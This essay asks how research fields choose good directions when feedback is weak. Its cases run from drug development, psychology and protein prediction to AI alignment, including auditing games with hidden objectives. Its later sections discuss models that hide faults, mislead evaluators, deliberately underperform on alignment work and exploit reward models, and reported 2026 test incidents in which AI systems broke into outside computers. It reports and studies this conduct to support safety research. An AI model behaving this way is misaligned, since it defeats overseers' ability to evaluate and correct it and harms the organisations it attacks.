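The long decline stopped around 2010, without much of a recovery. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs through its main drug centre in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives 50, 37, 55 and 50 for 2021 to 2024, so approvals have been higher than before but are not clearly rising. Half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases.

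Scannell and Bosley attribute much of the improvement to genetics, which has made it easier to build good models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Their explanation would predict this. But a drug for a rare disease helps fewer people, so counting approvals overstates the recovery.

Costs have also continued to rise. Deloitte, a consultancy, follows the twenty largest drug companies. Its *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Overall US prices rose by about half over that period, so inflation explains only part of the increase. Deloitte forecasts a return of 7.0% on the companies' research spending in 2025, but only 2.9% without the new GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. One class of drugs therefore accounts for more than half of the return, which supports the optimist's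 point that rare great successes can pay for many failures.

### Psychology and theories that fade away

Drug companies eventually learn whether a drug works by running a large human trial, but psychologists often have no equivalent test. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, observed that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as personality and social psychology, are seldom refuted or confirmed and instead "merely fade away as people lose interest".

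In a later paper, Meehl (1990) described how this happens. A new theory attracts enthusiasm and many experiments, but the results are ambiguous. Its supporters amend it and add special assumptions to explain awkward findings. Eventually experimenters move on without deciding that it was false. This resembles the random drift in the simulations of copying, where directions disappear without anyone learning whether they worked.

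Meehl placed part of the blame on significance testing, in which researchers ask whether a result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. He argued that two groups of people nearly always differ at least slightly, so a large enough study will find a significant difference in one direction or the other. A worthless theory that predicts only the direction will then be right about half the time.

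Suppose 5% of theories are good, and the test passes all of those and half of the rest. Fewer than 10% of the theories that pass are then good. Collecting more data does not raise that share, and it lets more of the worthless theories pass because larger studies can detect smaller differences. Meehl wanted theories to make riskier predictions, following a modified version of the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a good theory should rule out many possible results. A theory that predicts a difference of between 4 and 5 points is much less likely to pass by luck than one that predicts any difference above zero.

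Meehl's account of psychology closely matches the argument about selection. Psychologists had many theories and a lot of data, but their usual test could not separate good theories from bad ones. However, Meehl was relying on his judgement as an experienced psychologist and had not tallied what happened to the theories. He also allowed for some striking exceptions.

Letting theories fade away may also be less harmful than it sounds. *Ok I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl (2026)*, a statistics blog post, recommends that researchers build the best models they can and keep improving them as data arrive, making many small corrections without needing to refute a whole theory at once. If a theory's useful parts survive in its successors, the field can progress even when nobody formally rejects the original. Meehl complained that this accumulation was not happening.

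### Whether more papers bring new central ideas

Drug research and psychology had weak tests, but a field might also lose its ability to select good ideas because it produces too much for anyone to read. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) suggests two ways this could happen. Overloaded readers may judge each new paper by how it relates to well-known ones, and so overlook work that doesn't fit. Or new ideas may arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and none gets enough of it to spread.

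Chu and Evans analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, along with 1.8 billion citations. They compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. In electrical engineering, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

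The list of leading papers also changed less in large fields. Chu and Evans calculated the correlation between the rankings of the 50 most cited papers in one year and the next. The correlation was about 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000.

They also measured disruption. A paper scores highly if most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite the work it built on. The table gives the share of papers with scores in the top 5% of the whole dataset, and the number of papers this share implies.

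| Papers published in a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundredfold increase in papers goes with only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so their share falls sharply. If the measure is sound, there are strongly diminishing returns to more papers, but these figures don't show that extra papers reduce the total number of disruptive ones. Researchers may still find it harder to notice 600 such papers among 100,000 than 88 among 1,000.

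#### Objections to the citation evidence

Large fields are often old, so age might explain the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, adjusted for the calendar year and for differences between subjects. After the adjustment, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive years' rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Size still matters, but much less than the unadjusted comparison suggests. A hundredfold increase would add about 0.18, whereas the difference between small and large fields was 0.49 before the adjustment.

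Some of the remaining effect could come from the measures themselves. The leading papers in a large field receive more citations each year, so chance changes their order less. A paper with many references is also less likely to score as disruptive, because later papers have more chances to cite one of them. If reference lists are longer in large fields, disruption scores will be lower there even when the work is equally original.

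A field can also progress rapidly while its most cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, which they acknowledge would be hard to call stagnant. The same 1976 paper has been the field's most cited every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists cite it because they use the method, so its citation count is weak evidence about whether new ideas are succeeding.

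*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about their findings, calls the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for discoveries that a small laboratory can check for itself. Its examples are the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning (the use of large neural networks), which both spread quickly through very large fields. These examples suggest that a field's size is less of an obstacle when researchers can easily see that something works.

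The study also counts papers rather than research directions, and ten thousand new papers might all pursue one approach. The results are therefore better evidence about the harm of overloading readers than about whether a field should try more approaches.

### When a field acquires a shared test

#### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. Until the 1990s, researchers mostly tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew, so they could adjust a method until it gave the right answers. It was also hard to compare one group's claims with another's.

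In 1994, the biologist John Moult and his colleagues organised the first CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. Entrants predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the protein chain a prediction puts close to the right place.

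The contest grew from about 35 groups in 1994 to around 200 a decade later. At first, some groups simulated the physical forces on the chain, some copied the structure of a related protein, and others tried to fit the sequence to a library of known shapes. The CASP results showed which approaches worked for which proteins. Assembling a structure from fragments of known ones soon became a leading method for difficult proteins, while purely physical simulation fell behind.

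Progress on the hardest proteins then slowed. From about 2006 to 2014, the best scores stayed roughly between 30 and 40. They reached about 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, both times because of AlphaFold, a neural network system from the AI company DeepMind. By 2022, most leading groups were building on AlphaFold.

The blind test made this rapid change possible. DeepMind was a newcomer, and other researchers might have argued for years about its claims if its own tests had been the only evidence. But the same blind test had existed throughout the slow years. Progress sped up once researchers had learned to infer from mutations that tend to occur together which parts of a protein touch, sequence databases had grown, and neural networks had become good enough to use them.

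Success on a shared test also helps only with the problem the test measures. Scannell points out that computer scientists and molecular biologists worked together on protein folding for seventy years, which overlapped with the fall in drug productivity. Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist design a molecule that binds to it, but it does not show whether the binding will help a patient.

#### Speech and language technology

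Speech recognition had a similar problem in the 1960s. Researchers could demonstrate systems that worked on a few chosen speakers or sentences, but these demonstrations gave funders little basis for comparing the systems. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained in 1969 that researchers were building systems without learning much from them. A few years earlier, he had led a committee whose critical report on machine translation contributed to large cuts in US funding.

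In the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund speech recognition around common evaluations. Every group received the same recordings for training, and a government laboratory scored their systems on recordings they had not seen. The main measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

Before this, researchers had pursued hand-written rules about language, stored templates matched to sounds, and statistical models that learned from recordings. Within about a decade, nearly all the leading systems used hidden Markov models, a family of statistical models. Error rates fell year after year, and researchers moved on to harder tasks, such as telephone conversations. DARPA and others later used common evaluations for machine translation, where statistical methods also displaced hand-written rules.

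Fewer methods competed and the field progressed faster, as expected from the argument about selection. But the test also favoured whatever worked best at the time. Some researchers had tried neural networks for speech in the late 1980s, and a few groups kept developing them, but they remained a minority approach for about twenty years. Around 2011, larger networks reduced the error rate on telephone conversations by about a third, and most of the field soon adopted them. This improvement would have taken longer if the field had dropped everything except the leading method. Computers in 1990 were too slow for such networks, so even an accurate test could not have revealed their eventual value.

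### Hard problems, new data and the case against the claim

Fields with good tests may progress faster because their problems are easier. Meehl listed twenty difficulties with psychology's subject matter, apart from its weak statistical methods. The diseases that still lack good laboratory models may also be the hardest to treat. In both psychology and medicine, the difficulty of the subject could cause both the weak tests and the slow progress, and then a better test would help less than a comparison between fields suggests.

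Better tests also tend to arrive with other improvements. DARPA gave speech researchers shared recordings as well as a shared score, and computers became much faster over the same years. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that biologists had been filling since the 1970s. Genetic evidence about drug targets helps companies find new candidates as well as choose between existing ones. People also tend to remember shared tests that preceded a breakthrough much better than those that brought a field no gains.

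The comparison of drug programmes with and without genetic support is least affected by these problems, because the programmes ran in the same industry during the same years. It supports the claim that better selection helps, though genetically supported targets may differ from the others in other ways.

Protein structure prediction from about 2006 to 2014 is the strongest case against the claim. The field had a prompt, blind test closely tied to its goal, and well over a hundred groups competed, yet the best scores on the hardest proteins hardly changed. The field lacked a direction that worked, as well as the data and computing power to make one possible. Funding new approaches in those years would have achieved much more than improving the test.

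A defender of the argument can reply that it applies only to fields that have little feedback and whose existing directions probably include one that would work, and that protein structure prediction in those years met neither condition. But researchers could see from the scores how badly their existing methods did, so they knew they needed new ideas. Without such a test, researchers may be unable to tell whether their field has a good direction they have failed to recognise or has none.

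## Arguments about judging alignment methods before superhuman systems exist

Alignment researchers cannot run the test that matters most to them, because it requires superhuman systems, which nobody has built. Protein researchers, by contrast, knew how badly their methods were doing because the CASP contest compared each prediction with a measured structure. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers gain knowledge, compared their task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. A doctor with that task would have no patients to examine and no infected cells to test drugs on.

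Shimi did not think the task was hopeless. Some researchers study the closest existing analogues of future systems, some work on current technology that may lead to them, and others reason about the problem in the abstract. All three approaches can produce knowledge, but applying a result about today's systems to future ones requires an analogy or extrapolation, and someone has to judge whether it holds. Shimi therefore wanted researchers to borrow methods from any field that could help and to say explicitly which ones they relied on.

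### What reasoning alone can settle

Shimi took his examples from theoretical computer science, where people often prove things about programs that nobody has written. One example addresses the common hope that a very intelligent system will understand what people really want and therefore do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system may understand a wish without caring about it. Shimi compared this thesis to proofs that certain techniques cannot settle a famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians can use those proofs to quickly reject any attempt that relies only on those techniques, even though the problem remains open. Researchers can likewise use the thesis to reject any proposal that relies on intelligence alone to make a system behave well.

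Another example concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people pursue the measure itself. A runner who tries to maximise how often she puts on her running shoes will spend her time putting them on and taking them off instead of running. Critics object that the law assumes a fixed goal, whereas people's wants change. Shimi answered that if a fixed goal is already too hard to achieve, a changing one must be too. This argument works only if a changing goal really is harder to achieve. People dispute that premise, but they then know what they need to argue about.

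Bostrom also argued that many different goals would lead a system to do the same things, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Alex Turner and his colleagues proved a version of this for simple mathematical worlds with certain symmetries. In these worlds, a goal assigns a value to each state, and most ways of shuffling those values among the states produce a goal that rewards such behaviour. However, developers do not pick goals at random, so a critic can still argue that training tends to produce the exceptions.

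Reasoning like this gives a field quick feedback, most of it negative. It can rule out a research direction that rests on a known mistake, but it seldom shows which of two directions that avoid the mistake is better.

### Four obstacles to a decisive test

Scientists and engineers usually assume that they can observe what they study and try again after a failure. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists several such assumptions and argues that alignment researchers have to defend each of them. Some of these assumptions fail in other fields too, but Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because they all fail at once. Four obstacles matter most for choosing between research directions, and each interferes in a different way with the evidence that would validate a direction.

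#### Nobody has built the target system

Geologists and evolutionary biologists cannot observe past events directly, but they can study the rocks and fossils those events left. Future AI systems have left nothing to examine, so decisive evidence about whether alignment methods work on them will come only once they exist.

As in the earlier example of twenty directions, a late signal is still useful if a field can keep its directions going until the signal arrives. But AI companies, rather than alignment researchers, control when the test arrives, because they build the more capable systems, and a company may commit to a method before anyone learns whether it works.

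Researchers can get useful evidence about alignment methods sooner by choosing an easier target. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people only need to align a system good enough to make more progress on alignment than they can. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defends a similar plan, in which AI systems first match the best human alignment researchers. Experiments on current models would be better evidence about such systems than about vastly superhuman ones, because such systems would be more like current models.

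#### Methods may work only on weaker systems

A safety method may succeed today partly because today's models are weak. A monitor that catches a model lying may depend on the model lying clumsily. Repeating the experiment on a hundred similar models will not correct this bias, because each result will be favorable for the same reason.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Nate Soares, 2023) argues that an alignment method can pass tests on weaker systems and still fail on superhuman ones. Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which had passed many tests but would give wrong results for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. He also imagines testing a would-be dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. The man may behave well because the townspeople can still remove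 him, so the test shows little about what he would do with an army.

Carlsmith replies that people often make sound predictions about situations they have never observed. He can be confident that someone he knows well will not stab him, even if he has never handed that person a butcher's knife. A critic therefore has to explain why the new situation differs in a way that matters. Soares's reason is that a system with a real opportunity to seize power has an option it lacked in every test.

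Researchers can also try to measure how well a method carries over to harder problems. They can train a model on easy problems, see how it behaves on harder ones that people can still check, and use the change in behaviour to predict what it will do on problems that nobody can check. Carlsmith warns that this fails if the model is behaving well to mislead the researchers.

Leike argues that failing to align current models, which he calls "easy mode", would be a reason to worry about aligning superhuman systems, but that succeeding would not guarantee success later. Suppose 5% of methods will work on superhuman systems. If all of those and 30% of the rest work on today's models, only about 15% of the methods that pass today will work later, but researchers can safely drop any method that fails.

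Dropping methods that fail is not always safe, because some alignment methods need capable models. One example is having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, which researchers proposed in 2018, before they had models that could argue well. Such a method could do badly in early tests and still be good, like the neural networks that speech researchers tried in the late 1980s.

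#### People cannot grade superhuman work

This obstacle would remain even after superhuman systems arrived. If reviewers cannot assess a system's work, they cannot tell whether the method used to align it has succeeded. Carlsmith gives the example of a large team of untrained online workers assessing a new string theory paper. Dividing the paper into small pieces or listening to AI systems debate it would probably not help them much. Physicists assessing superhuman physics might be in a similar position.

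At first, reviewers' judgments may only be noisy, because reviewers who know slightly too little to evaluate the work make scattered mistakes. Averaging several reviews removes some of this error. But developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, which rewards systems for any flaws that reviewers miss. The reviewers' mistakes then become biased, because they all tend to favour the system.

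Reviewers who can't fully check a piece of work can partly make up for this by considering who or what produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect probably couldn't invent a false story that good. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence, and the detective would need some other reason to think him honest. Researchers who study a model's internal activity hope to find such reasons for trusting the model.

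Researchers can test some remedies now. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then asking physicists from other specialities to use the system to reach those results. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. These experiments would measure how accurate a method of supervision is, but only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

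#### A serious failure may leave no second try

Shimi describes how often things broke during the Apollo programme. Engines shook violently or blew up, and metal sheets warped. Engineers tested and repaired everything until it stopped failing. Alignment researchers could not do this with a system whose first serious failure was irreversible, because the failure would give them clear feedback too late to use.

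The same obstacle biases the evidence people collect beforehand. They can safely run only tests in which a failure would do limited harm, so a long record of good results excludes the situations that worry them most. Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test how a superintelligent system would behave if it really could take over the world, but he doubts that it would have that opportunity as soon as it existed. He expects that it would be easier to contain if people did nothing with it except examine its internal workings. Soares suggests giving the first powerful systems the smallest tasks that would be enough, much as Newton's theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit.

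#### How the obstacles combine

Waiting until the target system exists would give researchers access to it, but Shimi points out that waiting makes sense only if people can recover from failures once the system arrives. If they can, the other obstacles become much less serious, because researchers will see which methods fail on stronger systems and correct them. Garriga-Alonso's view that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it is therefore an important challenge to the premise that alignment has little feedback.

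A reader of Soares's essay makes a similar point with the Wright brothers. They found that much of the published knowledge about flight was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the problem of control quickly once their gliders were good enough. More capable machines made safe flight easier. But the Wrights could damage a glider and build another, so the example supports optimism only if AI developers can also recover from a failure and try again.

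### Whether anyone can recognise good work

Soares thinks governments would find it extremely hard to tell real solutions from fake ones. He imagines that countries have halted the development of more capable AI and officials must decide which companies may continue. One company says its model rarely produces offensive text. Another reports that its tests have not yet found that its model can deceive people, and a third plans to have its AI systems monitor one another. The officials have no common standard for comparing these claims, and the companies have money and status. The correct answer may be that nobody understands the systems well enough to continue, but no company has a reason to say so.

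Soares would be more hopeful if several teams had shown that they understood existing AI models in depth. A team could do this by writing small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does, or by predicting a model's strange failures before anyone observed them. Researchers could get this kind of validation now. By Soares's own argument, a theory that passed such tests might still fail on much stronger systems, but officials would at least be choosing between theories whose risky predictions had proved correct.

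In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, objected to the idea that a funder who cannot judge alignment research could instead hire scientists with brilliant records in other fields. He argued that those scientists earned their records where they could quickly find out whether a result was good, and that they might not do equally well without such feedback. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Nobody knows how well a record in physics predicts ability in alignment, but it probably has some predictive value, since the habit of looking for errors in one's own work is useful in any field.

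Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky considers both men honest, and asks how people who could not settle that dispute would judge research by AI systems that might be lying. The dispute is good evidence that observers struggle to choose between experts by listening to them, but weaker evidence about judging research in general. Much of it was about systems that did not exist, and neither man could settle it with an experiment.

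### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

Leike was optimistic partly because he believed that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning although few of them could play professionally, and customers can compare phones they could never build. If the same is true of alignment research, AI systems can produce most of it while people concentrate on judging it.

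His most relevant evidence comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. He estimates that a paper takes its authors at least 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12, yet the two committees made the same decision on 77% of the papers. Chance would have produced about 65% agreement, so the reviewers did learn something in their 12 hours, though less than the 77% suggests.

The two committees' short lists of papers that deserved a talk or a special mention had only three papers in common. Leike also reports that the committees agreed on 94% of these decisions, but this figure is misleading because most of the agreement was on papers that neither committee chose. Committees that picked the same numbers of papers at random would have agreed about as often.

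Leike himself gives exceptions. Most people who buy nutritional supplements cannot test them without laboratory equipment, and many products do not contain what their labels claim. Evaluation is also harder when the producer tries to deceive the evaluator, or when the evaluator cannot safely run a program to see what it does. Leike says that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment, but that if it is false there, human researchers would have a problem too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

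#### Wentworth's reply

One of Leike's examples is NP, a class of mathematical problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems, but most computer scientists believe that it cannot always find one quickly. John Wentworth replied to this kind of argument that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As an example where checking is harder, he pointed out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

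Christiano answered that a customer can reject a program that is too obscure to check and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth worried that a dishonest supplier would look for programs that only seem clear. Christiano thought other AI systems could help by finding the flaws, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden flaws, and found that even laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly when someone showed them where to look.

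Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. A developer can fix every fault an AI critic reports and still not know whether the program is safe. This is the most important difficulty for alignment, because one remaining fault could matter more than all the faults already fixed.

Leike and Wentworth can both be largely right, because evaluating research can be easier than doing it and still be hard to do well. A reviewer may spend 1% as much effort as the author and still judge the work badly. To choose between research directions, a field needs judgements that are accurate, not just easy to make. The experiments on peer review suggest that people are better at finding faults than at ranking work that has no obvious faults. If AI critics mainly help people find more faults, a field could use them to rule out some directions with some confidence,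 but might still have trouble choosing among the rest.

#### Christiano's search for stories of failure

Christiano does alignment research by thinking of a way to train an AI system, then looking for a plausible story in which the system turns out badly misaligned anyway. If he finds one, he changes the proposal or abandons it.

For example, developers might reward a system for giving answers that people judge to be correct. The system could learn to give the most accurate answers it can, or it could learn to give the answers it predicts people will believe. Both strategies earn the same reward when people know the right answer, but the second earns more when people are mistaken. The second outcome is plausible enough for researchers to reject the proposal, at least in its simplest form, without training a system.

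The method gives feedback in hours or days and does not require a superhuman system. It is also very strict, because it rejects proposals that might have worked in practice. Suppose it passes only 20% of good directions but just 3% of bad ones. At a base rate of 5%, 26% of the directions that pass will be good, about twice the figure for the more lenient test in the mathematical model. But a field would have to test 100 directions, on average, for one good one to pass. Strict judgement therefore gives researchers a reason to propose more directions, if each takes little effort to propose and reject.

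These numbers are illustrative, and the real share of bad directions that pass depends on the critic. A proposal may survive because it is sound or because nobody has thought of the story in which it fails. People using Christiano's method look harder for that story, but they still have to decide when to stop.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Much of this disagreement treats alignment research as a single activity. Carlsmith divides it according to how people can check the results.

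| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Whether a clear measurement improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, new predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code behaves badly in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Defining agency, or making the overall case that a system is safe |

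He is fairly optimistic about normal science, because physicists and biologists have a good record of reaching agreement through experiments. Alignment researchers have some advantages over them. A neuroscientist has limited access to a living brain, whereas an AI researcher can read and change any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Conceptual research worries him more, because philosophers and long-range forecasters have a much weaker record of settling disagreements.

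Conceptual research can become empirical. The proposal to have AI systems debate each other was conceptual in 2018 and became testable as models improved. Carlsmith also thinks that experiments can help people judge conceptual work indirectly, by showing which forms of AI assistance make their judgements more accurate. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require more conceptual research, but is cautiously optimistic that automating alignment research will not require major conceptual advances.

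If Carlsmith is right, the premise that alignment has little feedback is true of only part of the field. Researchers trying to reduce cheating in current models can test many approaches and measure whether they are succeeding. But a funder comparing two such approaches also has to ask which will still work on superhuman systems, and no current experiment settles that. Carlsmith accepts that the overall case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because someone must combine many experimental results into one judgement of risk. So even if a research direction consists entirely of normal science, the decision to fund it over another can depend on conceptual argument.

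#### Whether normal science avoids the problem

In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a reader argued that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. He had tried to find out how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He concluded that the shorter figure was actually the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, which it can do by drifting away. A scientist who only repeated the experiments would keep getting both numbers, and might attribute the difference to the complexity of biology. Finding the mistake requires questioning whether the experiment measures what it is thought to measure.

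Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such thoughts, but he had defined conceptual research by how people check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can test that with an experiment.

The reader answered that this helps only after someone has made the suggestion. People can usually check an important idea that an AI system reports is missing from a paper, but they have no similar way to confirm that nothing is missing when it reports that the paper looks fine. He said that current language models already approve explanations that contain a basic confusion.

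Carlsmith responded that companies face the same difficulty when they use AI for biology or to improve AI itself, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. The reader largely accepted this, since AI systems that are bad at conceptual work would also be bad at normal science. The argument is a reasonable ground for hope unless a system deliberately performs worse on alignment research than on other work, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

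The exchange leaves alignment at a practical disadvantage to fields like biology. A biologist who mistakes one quantity for another may get conflicting results and puzzle over them until somebody finds the error. An alignment researcher might measure how well a model hides its faults and believe she is measuring how few it has. If the two go together in every current model, no result will conflict with her interpretation until a stronger model behaves differently.

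Another reader thought Carlsmith's categories were a distraction and that he should have ranked research by how easy it is to check instead. This reader argued that scientists with good judgement often work out the truth early, then collect evidence until everyone else has to agree, as they did with continental drift. Philosophers seldom have evidence that strong, so bad ideas survive and their supporters hire more people who share them. If alignment is like philosophy, a few researchers may already know which directions are best without being able to show it.

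### What the systems of 2026 changed

In late 2025, alignment researchers had few dramatic model failures to learn from. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most language models of the time as fairly well aligned, but its author expected alignment to become substantially harder.

The following year brought more serious evidence. During tests in 2026, AI systems from two leading developers broke into the computers of outside organisations.

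Events like these are strong evidence about whether a particular model is reliable. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a reliable model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident while an unreliable one has a 50% chance. After one incident, the probability that the model is unreliable rises from 50% to 98%. If the developers learn of the incident before release, they have clear evidence in time to hold the model back.

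Incidents reveal much less about which research direction will work on stronger systems. Nearly every method is still unfinished, so incidents are likely whether or not the method will eventually succeed. If an incident has a 60% chance of happening with a method that will succeed and an 80% chance with one that won't, one incident lowers the method's estimated chance of success only from 50% to 43%. These probabilities are invented, but an incident is weak evidence whenever it is nearly as likely in either case.

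It is also hard to tell which method failed in an incident, because developers train a model in several ways, restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does. A model that breaks out of a test environment may have had bad aims, or it may have pursued its assigned task too literally in an environment with poor barriers. Researchers who favour better training and those who favour better containment can each read the same incident as support for their own work.

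If developers change a model until a test stops detecting bad behaviour, they may have removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it. Carlsmith thinks people should not assume that the model always learns to hide it. He distinguishes between training a model directly on a test and keeping the test aside to check the result. Passing a test that was kept aside is much better evidence that the behaviour is gone.

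The events of 2026 give evidence for both sides of the dispute about second tries. Developers discovered the failures, stopped some of their work and could study what went wrong, as one would expect if Garriga-Alonso is right. People also understood the incidents well enough to describe them, so the systems' behaviour was not yet beyond human judgement. But some of the harm occurred during tests that were supposed to be safe, which is a reason to doubt that developers can always confine failures to settings where they do little damage.

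Researchers could learn more about research directions from such failures if they planned for them. A company could train versions of a model that differ only in the alignment method, repeat this at several sizes, and see which method loses its effect most slowly as the models become more capable. This would cost far more than studying an incident afterwards. Comparing methods on models with deliberately planted flaws is cheaper, though the flaws are artificial.

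Soares's idea of predicting failures in advance would take even fewer resources. Before a company tests its next model, researchers in each direction could write down how they expect it to fail and which safeguards they expect to hold. One round of predictions would prove little, since a correct one might be luck. A record over several generations of models would show whose understanding of one generation carries over to the next, though only up to the strongest system built so far.

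## Tests on models with planted flaws

Alignment researchers cannot test their methods on superhuman systems, but they can train a flaw into a current AI model and see whether a method finds or fixes it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", a term biologists use for animals such as fruit flies and mice, which they can breed with a chosen defect to study its effects.

With a model organism, researchers can check their results against a known answer, which most alignment experiments lack. But companies want to find flaws that nobody planted, and a method that does well on planted flaws may do badly on those.

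### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism and keeps its flaw secret. A second team investigates the model and reports what it believes is wrong, and the first team compares the report with the flaw it planted. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Their model had a secret aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training by predicting how much people would like them. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model that exploits those mistakes can get high scores for worse answers.

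The training had three stages. First, the model learned from invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring answers that recommend films or contain unnecessary decimal places. The researchers then trained it to exploit all but five of these mistakes, and finally to avoid admitting this under questioning. The model exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later followed the same stages to make a copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

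Four teams investigated the model without knowing the flaw, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The three may have succeeded because they could search the data, not because they could examine internal activity. Marks points out that anyone who came across one of the invented documents would immediately understand most of the flaw. Four teams are also too few to measure a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts runs from 19% to 99%.

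The copy, which used a different base model and simpler training, gave different results for some methods. Two of these methods try to get around a model's training by having it write the user's next message or complete a sentence about the assistant in the third person. On the original model, they revealed information about the flaw in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that both rates fell nearly to zero on the copy. A method's score can therefore depend on how researchers planted a flaw, even when the flaw is meant to be the same.

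### Marks's proposal

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as many times as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had agents play the same game and found that a single agent solved it 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling many agents' findings raised the figure to 42%. When the researchers varied the agents' tools, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data made the most difference.

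Marks thought this comparison of tools was much more important than the agents. In August 2025 he proposed that auditing researchers aim to build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. This would make auditing an example of what Carlsmith calls number-go-up research.

Model diffing, for example, compares two versions of a model to see what has changed. Researchers usually judge a diffing technique by whether its output looks sensible. Under Marks's proposal, they would give the technique to an agent and measure whether the agent became better at discovering, say, that training on insecure code had made a model misbehave in other ways. A funder could then compare model diffing with a very different direction by how much each helped the agent. However, this works only for directions that produce a tool an agent can use, so a funder couldn't use it to assess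 agent foundations.

Marks describes four problems caused by having no measure of progress. The field is hard to expand because newcomers do not know what to work on. People argue about which research directions to pursue. A few prominent researchers guide everyone else, although they disagree with one another and have limited time to give advice. Researchers also find it hard to judge their own projects until they see how others receive the finished paper.

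He did not think the measure was ready. There was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and his colleagues had used it both to improve their agents and to score them. He estimated that building the model had taken 8 to 12 person-months, though about 30% of that probably went into developing a reusable training technique. A similar model might now take 1.5 to 3 person-months.

Marks also worried that researchers would develop techniques that worked only on model organisms. He suggested testing auditing agents on released models whose flaws people had discovered in use, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. This would show whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on real ones.

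### Objections to scoring auditing tools

Richard Ngo objected that a major scientific advance changes which questions people ask, so nobody can choose the right score for it in advance. It would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to think of the theory. He also argued that a bad metric is worse than none, because it misleads people. He wanted junior researchers to learn to judge research for themselves, and thought chasing someone else's metric would teach them not to.

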